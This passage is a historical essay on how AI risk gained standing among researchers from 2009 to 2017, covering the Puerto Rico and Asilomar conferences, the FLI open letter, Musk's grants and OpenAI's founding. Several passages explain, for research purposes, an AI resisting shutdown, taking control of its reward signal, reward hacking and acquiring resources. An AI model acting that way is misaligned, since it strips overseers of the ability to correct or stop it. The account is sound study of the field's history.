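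The four o'clock session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind and others. The subject, which had embarrassed researchers for years, took up about a fifth of the formal sessions and came on the second afternoon, after the guests had spent two days together. On both afternoons they also had more than two hours on the beach for what the programme calls "free play/breakout sessions". Nobody was reporting what they said there, so they may have learned as much about their colleagues' views on the beach as in the talks.

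### What the guests already thought

Selman's slides for that session are about the best evidence of what people thought when they arrived. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman described a change of sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers" over the previous five years. He wrote that in 2009 they had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings too alarmist, partly because they came from outside AI, but that more of them now thought human-level AI was approaching.

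Selman's main reason was that machine perception was finally starting to work. Researchers had spent decades on methods for reasoning and planning that assumed somebody would supply a description of the surroundings. Robots could not see or hear well enough to produce one, so these methods were of limited use outside the laboratory. A system that can recognise the objects in a room can use all that earlier work at once. He expected the combination to be a "game changer", though he listed common sense and the deeper meaning of language among the remaining problems.

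Selman was describing a change that had already happened, so the conference can't have caused it. He might have tailored his remarks to his audience or misjudged his colleagues, but he had heard many of them discuss the same question when he co-chaired the 2009 panel. His account suggests that at least some guests came to Puerto Rico with opinions they hadn't yet had much chance to express.

Selman also told the guests that researchers had "no consensus" about what to do. He compared them with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. The biologists faced immediate dangers and could reduce them by containing their experiments and banning a few. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but could hardly restrict the underlying technology, since self-driving cars need it too. He preferred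 to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one.

Conn, writing for the organisers, gives a different account, in which relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference and essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. Both statements could be true even if the conference persuaded no one, because FLI may not have invited most of the researchers who hadn't been thinking about safety.

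### A public list of names

Under the confidentiality rules, the eighty guests learned what the others thought, but their colleagues at home did not. The letter solved this problem by giving every guest something to endorse in public without revealing what anyone had said in private.

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, about as many as had attended the conference. Three days later, the University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) reported hundreds of signatories. AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an editor's note that nearly 7,000 people had signed, many of them AAAI Fellows. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than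 8,000. Most signatories were not eminent AI researchers, and anyone who signed in the second week could see that signing was safe.

The early signatories therefore matter most. They included Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, along with Horvitz, Norvig and the founders of DeepMind. Yudkowsky signed too. A researcher who had dismissed AI risk as the hobby of people like him now had to explain why the president of her professional society had signed the same letter. The University of Washington announced in a news item that two of its professors had signed, although Andrew Davison of Imperial College had felt the need to apologise on his website for taking the subject seriously.

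What the signers meant is harder to establish. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which few people would oppose. A longer document that the letter endorsed covered loss of control among many other topics. It even quoted the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, along with the panel's wish for more research, so a sceptic could sign without contradicting himself.

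In August 2015 GiveWell, whose staff had attended the conference, wondered whether the signers had meant to endorse research on loss of control. If they had, it reasoned, their support was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had not, and had signed without saying so, then the people best placed to examine the issue were apparently not examining it, which was also worrying. By this reasoning, a signature is a reason for concern whatever the signer meant. GiveWell did not consider a third kind of signer, who had thought about loss of control, considered it remote, and saw no harm in including it on a long list.

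A colleague who sees the signature learns only that this person is willing to appear on such a list, not which kind of signer this is. That is still useful if she wants to know whether she can safely raise the subject herself.

Later in January, Conn writes, Russell spoke about the long-term future of AI to about 500 people at AAAI's annual conference. FLI ran a booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July and helped to organise a symposium at NIPS in December. By July, according to MIRI, Selman and Russell had become research advisers to the organisation, which was best known for its alarm about AI. Six years earlier, Selman had helped to write a report recommending that scientists reassure the public about AI. Soares, MIRI's director, called FLI's conference the turning point.

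But the change was mostly in what researchers were willing to discuss or sign. In November 2015, ten months after the conference, The New Yorker reported that many prominent researchers still found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction.

### Earlier meetings

The panel that Horvitz set up for AAAI in 2008 had already brought respected people together to discuss AI risk, but that wasn't enough to make the subject respectable. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng, Etzioni, Mitchell and Dietterich. After months of discussion by email and telephone, most of them met privately at Asilomar in February 2009. They chose the place partly for its association with the biologists who met there in 1975.

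The panel's terms of reference, published by AAAI, included addressing "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the future. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said some technologists were replacing religion and their ideas resonated with the Rapture, the belief that God will carry the faithful to heaven. He felt the profession would eventually have to make a statement. He was responding to a public that had grown excited or frightened, whereas Tegmark wanted researchers to take up a subject they had neglected.

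Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that had studied these questions suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But panelists also wanted research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was. The signers of the 2015 letter asked for something fairly similar, but a reader of the 2009 report would have concluded that serious people did not worry about AI risk.

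At least one member disagreed with the overall verdict. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports David McAllester saying that machines would definitely out-think people eventually, and might do so within a couple of decades. The chairs' summary gave the panel's general opinion without attributing views to individuals, so another researcher who agreed with McAllester could have read it and felt more alone than before. A meeting can create a shared belief that the field is unworried, just as it can create one that the field is concerned, and that belief can be partly wrong.

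The meeting did have an effect. Horvitz later wanted a permanent version of the panel, and in early 2014 he proposed a 100-year study of AI's influence on society to Stanford, which accepted that June. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, set out 18 topics for it. One was loss of control, including how to lower the chance of a dangerous superintelligence. He still thought that some of the anxiety might prove unwarranted, and that studies could reduce it by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible. But one of the most senior people in the field had put the question on a university's research agenda before *Superintelligence* came out and half a year before Puerto Rico.

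The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) conferences had the opposite weakness from AAAI's. Bostrom and his colleagues took the danger seriously, but they were philosophers, and their subject had little standing in computer science. Hassabis spoke at the first conference, in January 2011. In December 2012 FHI hosted a conference on building artificial general intelligence, then held its own on the consequences. Sandberg writes that the September 2013 meeting, where Russell gave the keynote, also attracted the philosopher Daniel Dennett. AI researchers generally took little notice of these conferences.

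These conferences may have had a slower effect through the people who attended. Hassabis and Russell joined the committee for the Puerto Rico conference, and Bostrom, Sandberg and several of their FHI colleagues were guests. But Hassabis had founded a company with people who shared his concern about AI risk, so his interest can't be credited to FHI alone. The table compares the meetings.

| Meeting | Organiser | Main guests | Public result |
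|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2009 | AAAI | AI researchers | Reassuring report by the two chairs |
| Oxford, 2011–2013 | FHI | Philosophers, futurists and some AI researchers | Talks |
| Puerto Rico, 2015 | FLI | AI researchers, advocates, economists and lawyers | Open letter with signatures |
| Asilomar, 2017 | FLI | Much the same mixture | 23 principles with signatures |

### Which differences mattered?

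AAAI was the field's own professional society, while FLI was less than a year old, relied on volunteers, and had a cosmologist as its president, so the sponsor's prestige can't explain the difference. But FLI had a committee full of people whom AI researchers already trusted, and a purpose that suited its advocates. AAAI lacked such a purpose in 2009, though it had the trusted people, and FHI had few of those people despite having the purpose.

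The guests also differed, which probably mattered. In 2009 AI researchers reviewed the writings about an intelligence explosion, but nobody from MIRI or FHI was on the panel to defend them. At Puerto Rico a researcher could ask Bostrom or Yudkowsky directly what he meant, and see whether he was as odd as people said. Five members of the 2009 panel (Selman, Dietterich, Mitchell, David Parkes and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden) appear in the Puerto Rico photograph. Because they took part in both meetings, they offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but only Selman left a clear account of what had changed, and he credited machine perception.

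Selman's account strongly supports the view that timing mattered. In 2009 he and Horvitz wrote that AI scientists openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing, and contrasted this with the urgency the biologists felt in 1975. By January 2015 Selman thought progress was accelerating dramatically. If AAAI had repeated its private meeting that month with the same members, the report would probably have been less reassuring.

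Even if the 2009 report had been less comfortable, nobody could have added a name to it after reading it, whereas Hinton and Etzioni could sign the letter without going to Puerto Rico. I think this best explains how a meeting of 80 people reached a whole field so fast. A letter may not need a conference of its own, though. In July 2015 FLI published another letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Conn reports that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it. Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, presented it at the regular IJCAI conference. But FLI already had the contacts and reputation it had gained in January, and killer robots had never carried the same stigma as superintelligence.

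Comparing so few meetings can't separate these causes any further. FLI's first conference had better timing, a broader guest list and a signed letter all at once, and it followed a year of publicity that the earlier meetings lacked.

Researchers who thought the future of AI was a nonsense subject were also likely to decline an invitation to discuss it in Puerto Rico in the first week of January. The committee leaned towards people who took the subject seriously, since Russell, Legg and Murray Shanahan were all on Alexander's later list of prestigious researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence. So was Richard Sutton, who gave one of the four opening talks. The quick agreement at Puerto Rico is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

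The selection of sympathetic guests makes it hard to show that the conference persuaded people, because these guests needed less persuading. But sympathetic people who have been keeping quiet gain the most from meeting one another, and what they said when they got home could still surprise colleagues who hadn't attended.

### Asilomar, 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its second conference from 5 to 8 January 2017, at the same site in California as the meetings of 1975 and 2009. It began with a two-day workshop where grant recipients discussed their progress after a year or more of research funded by Musk. The main conference lasted two and a half days. Its confidentiality rule was jokingly called "FrieNDA", after the non-disclosure agreement, and FLI published only the talks whose speakers agreed.

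Scott Alexander wrote the fullest account by a guest, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He had tried to decline the invitation because he was a psychiatrist who had never written a program longer than one line. The organisers told him that they wanted people from many fields to discuss risks ranging from unemployment and drones to superintelligence. On the way from the airport he shared a car with the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, a United Nations chemical weapons inspector and two computer science professors.

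Alexander saw the conference partly as "a coming-out party" for research on AI safety. The audience particularly liked a talk that urged researchers to break the taboo on the subject. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly researching it too.

The story fits pluralistic ignorance so neatly that it calls for some caution. Alexander had it at second hand at best, and the conference's rules kept him from naming the speaker, so nobody can check whether it was embellished. It is also undated, and each man may have hidden his interest before 2015, in which case the story describes attitudes before the Puerto Rico conference. But the speaker evidently thought the taboo still needed breaking two years after Puerto Rico, and the audience agreed enough to applaud.

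Alexander also thought the organisers had made it easy to attend by putting an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs. He joked that guests could tell their friends they had come for the other subjects and "only" happened to hear Musk on superintelligence. He was guessing at the organisers' motives, but the 2015 programme had the same arrangement, and the organisers had used the range of topics to persuade Alexander himself. The mixture can't have been sufficient, since an FHI conference in 2008 had already discussed AI alongside other threats to civilisation, with Yudkowsky among the speakers. But few people who build AI for a living would have had a reason to go to that one.

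The talks also gave researchers something to work on. Alexander reports much interest in a reply to Omohundro's argument that a machine will resist being switched off. The reply proposes a machine that is uncertain what people want and treats its reward as evidence about that, rather than as the goal itself, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan has a 3/4 chance of being worth +10 to people and a 1/4 chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5. If it leaves the off switch to a person who can tell which case is real, that person will stop the bad plan and the expected value rises to 7.5, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone.

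The advantage depends on the person knowing better. If the person presses the switch at random half the time, leaving the switch alone is worth only 1.25, and the machine does better by ignoring people. The technical guests also told Alexander that the idea would mean rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up. Even so, a young researcher could write a paper about it, which had been much harder to do with a general warning about extinction.

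Alexander was less sure how far the guests agreed. Many public sceptics of superintelligence heard prestigious colleagues call for an end to the taboo, saw the audience applaud, and then heard people talk about their lucrative grants. He thought the conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was sympathetic to the cause and grateful for the invitation, so he had no motive to belittle the result.

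If he was right, the conference may have replaced one misunderstanding with another. Researchers had once hidden their worry because they thought nobody shared it. Now a guest who thought the worry was foolish might hide his doubts and overestimate how many of the colleagues applauding around him were sincere.

Alexander did check for a biased sample on another question, whether machines were already causing unemployment. Most of the economists at the conference thought they were, but a friend reminded him that economists who go to AI conferences might not be typical. He looked up a regular poll of leading economists and found them uncertain but leaning the same way. He doesn't report a similar check on the AI researchers.

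Disagreements were easier to see when the guests had to agree on wording. In breakout sessions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017), groups discussed which basic principles everyone could accept. Alexander thought most of the proposals were platitudes, such as the idea that AI's benefits should go to everybody. At his table, a Harvard philosopher calmly led the group to answers that seemed obvious. Friends at other tables reported reactions ranging from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment, and his girlfriend told him that some groups "did everything short of come to blows".

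The guests were also mostly American and European. When they discussed how to keep rival countries from racing to build superintelligence without testing it, they realised they had few contacts among AI researchers in China or Russia. Alexander therefore asked the readers of his blog for introductions.

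## Did donor money lead the change or follow it?

According to Conn, Musk announced at the end of the Puerto Rico conference that he would give FLI $10 million for research. FLI made the gift public on 15 January 2015. CSER (2015), whose advisers included Musk, said that most of the money would pay for technical research on AI and the rest for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy.

Musk presented himself as following the experts. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed with them and was therefore giving the money. FLI repeated this account in July. Both had a reason to favor it, because a donation looks better as a response to researchers' concerns than as the cause of them. Musk had been comparing AI to nuclear weapons since August, so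 the letter can't have been the source of his worry. But it came with a list of research topics, which may have given him something to fund.

The dates mostly support him. Hundreds of people had signed FLI's letter by 14 January, the day before the public learned of the gift, so the hope of a grant is a poor explanation for their signatures. The guests in Puerto Rico are a partial exception, because they could have heard about the money while deciding whether to sign.

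### The first grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for proposals soon afterwards. Its *AI grant results* (2015) reports that by 30 March it had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI had roughly $6 million to award in this round. It invited the strongest quarter of applicants to write full proposals by 17 May, and on 1 July it announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million over up to three years.

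Open Philanthropy gave the extra $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why and describes the terms of the competition. Musk's money had to go out at $2 million a year for three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend in full if any of the winners wanted only one or two years of support. Overhead costs could not exceed 15 percent. FLI told the finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000.

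Many of the winners were academics with no history of campaigning about AI risk. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, received money to study how a learning system can detect situations its designers never anticipated. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a former president of AAAI, would work on making AI systems explain their decisions. Stuart Russell got $342,727 from the Future of Life Institute for *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, to develop machines that learn what people want by observing them. Daniel Weld, one of the two professors whose signatures the University of Washington had advertised, got $200,000 from the institute for *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning*, to help planning programs tell good side effects from bad ones.

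The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for the joint Oxford and Cambridge centre. The full announcement, Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, also lists $111,757 for the Center for Applied Rationality and $88,050 for a summer programme on rationality. MIRI had helped start both. AI Impacts, a forecasting project, received $49,310 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Together, these awards make up nearly a quarter of the first round. Including a grant to Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and awards to other people connected with FHI would raise the advocates' share, but most of the money still seems to have gone to other people. Bostrom was both an academic and an advocate, so the line between the two groups is blurry.

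Two of the grant winners, Russell and Francesca Rossi, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. GiveWell sent representatives to the meeting that chose the winners and thought the panel had consistently chosen on quality, without favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. But GiveWell had its own ties to that community. It disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with Nate Soares, the director of MIRI, and that another was his predecessor there.

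### The donor that waited

GiveWell had known the arguments about AI risk for years and had interviewed Tallinn and people from the Singularity Institute in 2011. GiveWell says that when it began investigating global catastrophes as a possible cause for donors, it first tried to find out why mainstream computer scientists had hardly engaged with these arguments, rather than whether the arguments were sound. Its records list conversations with Tom Mitchell and Russell in February 2014 and with Dietterich that April, so it was consulting leading AI researchers by the time Hawking's article appeared.

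Open Philanthropy then heard about the Puerto Rico conference and paused its investigation, apart from keeping up with major new material such as Bostrom's book. Its staff attended the conference, and in March 2015 it named AI a priority. Around May, it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the people who had helped it read the applications.

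GiveWell's case is good evidence that the money followed the researchers. GiveWell had the arguments and access to donors well before 2015, but it lacked a sign that people in the field would take part. In its August 2015 write-up, it gave two reasons to think that useful work was possible: many machine learning researchers had called for more research, and FLI had received about 300 applications. The researchers' call came out of the conference, and their signatures gave Musk his stated reason to donate. His donation drew the applications, which encouraged another donor.

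Open Philanthropy's larger grants, such as the $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, may have made AI risk more respectable at the end of the period, but they came too late to explain the letter, the first workshops or the applications.

### What $7 million could do

The simplest way money could raise the standing of AI risk was by paying people to work on it. If fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment in 2014, as Soares estimated, funding 37 teams was a big expansion. But excluding the grant to Bostrom's centre, the average grant was only a little over $150,000. GiveWell also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have been funded elsewhere, so part of the apparent growth may have been research that would have happened anyway under another name.

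The amounts look even smaller next to what companies were spending. Emails from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, collected in the LessWrong post *OpenAI Email Archives*, include the pay of several researchers OpenAI hoped to hire in early 2016. The table compares one researcher's pay with the budgets GiveWell reports and with the FLI grants spread over three years.

| Item | Approximate value per year |
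|---|---|
| Pay of one researcher at Facebook, 2016 | $0.8 million |
| Budget of FHI, 2013 | $1 million |
| Income of MIRI, 2014 | $1.2 million |
| FLI's first round, all 37 teams | $2.4 million |
| Computing time in Microsoft's proposed deal with OpenAI, 2016 | $20 million |

The grants to all 37 teams therefore added up to about what Facebook would have spent on three well-paid researchers. For a university professor, $200,000 could still pay for a student or a postdoc, but several applicants told GiveWell they were thinking of withdrawing because the proposals were long and the budgets small. Some strong teams from leading institutions did withdraw between the rounds, and GiveWell suspected this was one reason deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

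The money may have mattered more as a signal. Musk's public warnings about AI cost him nothing, but giving $10 million showed that he was serious. Other researchers could also see that the grant winners included the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI, along with a MIRI researcher working on superintelligent systems. By accepting grants, they all committed to doing some work, which signing a letter did not require.

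A grant also gives a researcher an acceptable reason to take part. Someone who brings up superintelligence at lunch may have to explain her interest, but raising money is a normal part of a professor's job. In Kuran's terms, the grants raised the reputational reward for working on the subject without requiring anyone to change her private opinion. This could have affected even the about 260 applicants who got nothing, since they had already told FLI, and probably some of their colleagues, that they were willing to work on AI safety.

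Nobody has measured these effects separately. The small budgets suggest that payment alone did less than the other two, at least among deep-learning researchers, who had the most lucrative alternatives. Getting people together was also cheap compared with funding research. FLI estimated that its next safety conference would cost $150,000 or more, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute general support*. That is about the size of one average research grant.

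### Thiel and the early donors

Timelines Wiki names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of AI risk work between 2000 and 2012. Their support helped keep the Singularity Institute going for years but did not make its subject respectable among AI researchers, so private money was not sufficient to do that.

Musk's gift to FLI was bigger than what earlier donors had given, but by less than the headlines implied. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014 and slightly more in 2013, when a single donor gave about $525,000. FLI's first round of grants was worth only about twice as much per year. The bigger difference was that the early donors funded an organisation outside academia, while FLI funded professors whom other researchers already respected.

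Funding can even do harm if it goes to people who argue the case badly. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and wrote that MIRI's undiplomatic way of presenting AI risk had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of it, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. If that is right, some of the money that sustained the idea also put academics off it. Open Philanthropy supported MIRI and shared its values, so it had little reason to exaggerate the complaint.

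MIRI, by contrast, spent most of its effort until 2013 on writing, persuading intellectuals and running conferences, and only then turned to full-time technical research. When Open Philanthropy had advisers and outside academics assess five of its recent results, they mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably react this way whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to understand its approach. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but wanted to recognise that MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention.

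In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the yearly amount the funder had declined to give in 2016. By then professors were studying MIRI's subject, Berkeley had a centre for it, and conferences held workshops on it. Thiel, one of the subject's main early donors, had apparently stopped giving to it after 2015, just as it was gaining respectability.

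Comparing Thiel's donations with Musk's can't show that Musk's choice of recipients made the difference, because the timing also differed. Thiel gave before the deep-learning boom, Bostrom's book and FLI's letter. If he had offered professors $2 million a year in 2008, many might have refused to apply.

### OpenAI

The people who founded OpenAI in December 2015 were already worried about AI, so its founding was partly a result of AI risk's growing respectability. Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher at Google who became a co-founder, had signed FLI's letter. Conn records that he also spoke at an FLI media dinner in June alongside Russell and Tallinn.

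Altman's emails show some of what he thought at the time. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had concluded that it almost certainly wasn't. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that safety be a "first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI has published that email as well, which confirms that it is authentic.

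The emails are better evidence than what the founders said in court in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk testified that AI "could kill us all" and said OpenAI grew out of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humans first. When he testified, Musk owned a competitor of OpenAI and was trying to prove that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The verdict doesn't help either, because the jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

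Even the emails are uncertain evidence of Altman's views, because he wanted Musk's support and had a reason to echo his fears. They also mix the fear that nobody could control a very capable AI with the fear that Google would control it. Altman's remark about stopping AI suggests the first fear, but his view that the future would be safest if many people had the technology mainly addresses the second. In January 2016, after a correspondent sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander that criticised OpenAI's plan to share its work, Sutskever discussed a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in a machine's abilities. He accepted that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. So the founders did take loss of control seriously, though they wrote more about rivals in the 2015 emails.

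Altman also seems to have expected something like a respectability cascade. He was preparing a letter about regulation, and in June 2015 he offered to leave Musk's name off it and wait to publish it until the laboratory was under way. He suspected that "after it's out more people will be willing to get behind it".

The size of OpenAI's pledge was partly a signal. Greg Brockman, its future president, had $100 million in mind. Musk proposed $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He insisted that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others did not. By OpenAI's count, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk put his contribution at roughly $38 million,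 according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

OpenAI then contributed to the change by offering deep-learning researchers well-paid jobs at a laboratory whose founders talked about safety. FLI's grants had reached few of these researchers. But they may have joined for the science, the colleagues or the pay rather than for safety. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised their pay by $100,000 each because it feared counteroffers from DeepMind. Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, but neither his draft of the opening nor Altman's mentions any danger from AI. Perhaps they doubted that mentioning danger would attract the researchers they wanted.

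### Did the money manufacture a field?

Sceptics suspected from the start that Musk was buying agreement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) said that he had given the money to help save the world, "or so he thinks", and that it would go to "like-minded researchers". A critic could build a stronger case from GiveWell's disclosures. Donors, organisers and winners often knew one another, hardly anyone had worked on the subject full-time before the money arrived, and anyone funded to study a danger has an interest in others believing in it.

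The usual reply is that FLI could not have attracted 300 applications within about ten weeks of announcing the gift unless many researchers were already interested. FLI called the response overwhelming, given the short notice and the unusual topic. Applicants requested about 16 times what FLI had to spend, which is hard to explain if only a small group of friends was interested.

But academics apply for many grants, and three-quarters of these applicants never had to write a full proposal. The call also covered self-driving cars, jobs and autonomous weapons, and some applicants told GiveWell they weren't sure what research was eligible. GiveWell thought the proposals were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's poll of its reviewers had led it to expect. The applications therefore show that many researchers had ideas they could present as AI safety and no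 longer minded doing so, but not how many were worried about losing control of AI.

The best evidence would be what the 260 unsuccessful applicants did next. If many of them kept working on AI safety without FLI's money, they were probably interested already. GiveWell could not publish the rejected proposals, and it planned to follow only the winning teams' progress.

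## Did milder wording win people over, and what did it cost?

Applicants could propose such varied projects to FLI because its open letter had described the subject broadly. Other advocates were much blunter. In December 2014, a month before the letter, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that AI was an eventual "existential threat". He explained that "wiping out humanity" would be a side effect of a machine using every available resource to reach its goals. He also repeated Yudkowsky's line that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

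Muehlhauser signed the letter in January. Its text, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "danger" or "risk", and "control" appears once, in the name of a branch of engineering.

The two texts differ more in vocabulary than in substance. Muehlhauser expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, and acknowledged that the safety problem might prove easier than pessimists feared. He also reported a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists gave such machines, on average, only an 8 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Unlike the letter, however, his text named the worst outcome.

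### What a sceptic could sign

The letter defines "robust and beneficial" as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Someone who builds self-driving cars could read this as a call for reliability, while Yudkowsky could read it as a summary of the problem he had worked on for years, since Bostrom's paperclip machine does what its makers told it to do rather than what they wanted. The "potential pitfalls" could mean lawsuits or human extinction, and people could sign without deciding which.

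The longer document that accompanied the letter is more explicit, but the explicit parts come last. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI wrote the version that AAAI's magazine printed later in 2015, also titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They begin with jobs and then turn to law. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, they remark, the makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They then go through four headings for computer scientists twice, first for present-day systems and then for very capable ones.

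| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification ("Did I build the system right?") | Proving that a self-driving car meets its specification | Proving that a system stays safe while it rewrites itself |
| Validity ("Did I build the right system?") | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt in order to collect it again | A very capable system that takes control of its own reward signal |
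| Security | Protecting an AI system from hackers | Containing an AI system that might itself do harm |
| Control ("can I fix it?") | Passing control of a car between computer and driver | A system that avoids being switched off |

The long-term example of control restates Omohundro's argument about the chess robot in calmer language. The authors call it "a natural subgoal" for a system to avoid whatever would stop it from finishing its task. Acquiring resources is another, and they say this "could lead to undesired consequences", whereas Yudkowsky had written that an AI could use your atoms for something else. The most alarming phrase in the document, that superintelligences might "threaten humanity", is quoted from Horvitz's plan for the Stanford study. The term "friendly" AI appears only in the bibliography, in the title of a paper by Tegmark. Even when discussing an intelligence explosion,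 the authors invite researchers to "extend or critique" MIRI's approach, so people who thought MIRI's ideas were nonsense could support research to show that.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justifies long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. The chance of building machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks "need not be high, merely non-negligible". A homeowner with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house loses $300 a year on average, so a premium of about that size is reasonable. But this calculation depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability, and the paper never states how much people might lose to AI. Readers have to supply the loss themselves, whether unemployment or extinction. Insurance also pays out after a fire, whereas research has to prevent one, so the comparison assumes that work done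 now would help. Ng challenged that assumption when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### Was the tone deliberate?

Tegmark said he wanted the letter to sound sober. In a 2015 essay for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, he complained that scaremongering and other ill-informed views were nearly drowning out the calls for "a sober research agenda". He wrote that the media had described the letter as "apocalyptic" within a day. Selman's remark that the letter was partly meant to calm the press also suggests that the sober tone was intended.

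Neither man said that FLI left out extinction so that sceptics would sign. It is a reasonable guess, because Tegmark used stronger language in the Edge essay, comparing people to ants whose anthill is in the way of a planned hydroelectric dam. But the document names 18 people who commented on it, including Horvitz, Muehlhauser and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. A text with that many commenters tends to lose whatever any of them strongly dislikes, so the mild tone may have come as much from compromise as from strategy.

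If FLI hoped the open letter's careful wording would calm the press, it failed. Statt's CNET report, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". FLI's announcement, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), still listed CNET among its samples of media coverage. The wording could only win over people who read the letter itself, and AI researchers deciding whether to sign it had the most reason to read it.

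### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley did for the technical literature what the letter had done for public statements. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

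- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: a robot that earns its reward for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should learn to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone without asking the owner every time.
- Safe exploration: it should try out ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
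- Robustness to distributional shift: habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

The vase shows why these problems are harder than they look. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room by the shortest route, which breaks the vase, and 9 points for going round. It will break the vase to gain one point. The designer could subtract points for vases, but would then have to think of every other thing in the room that the robot might damage. A more general solution is to penalise change itself, so that the robot maximises

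task reward − λ · d(s, s₀),

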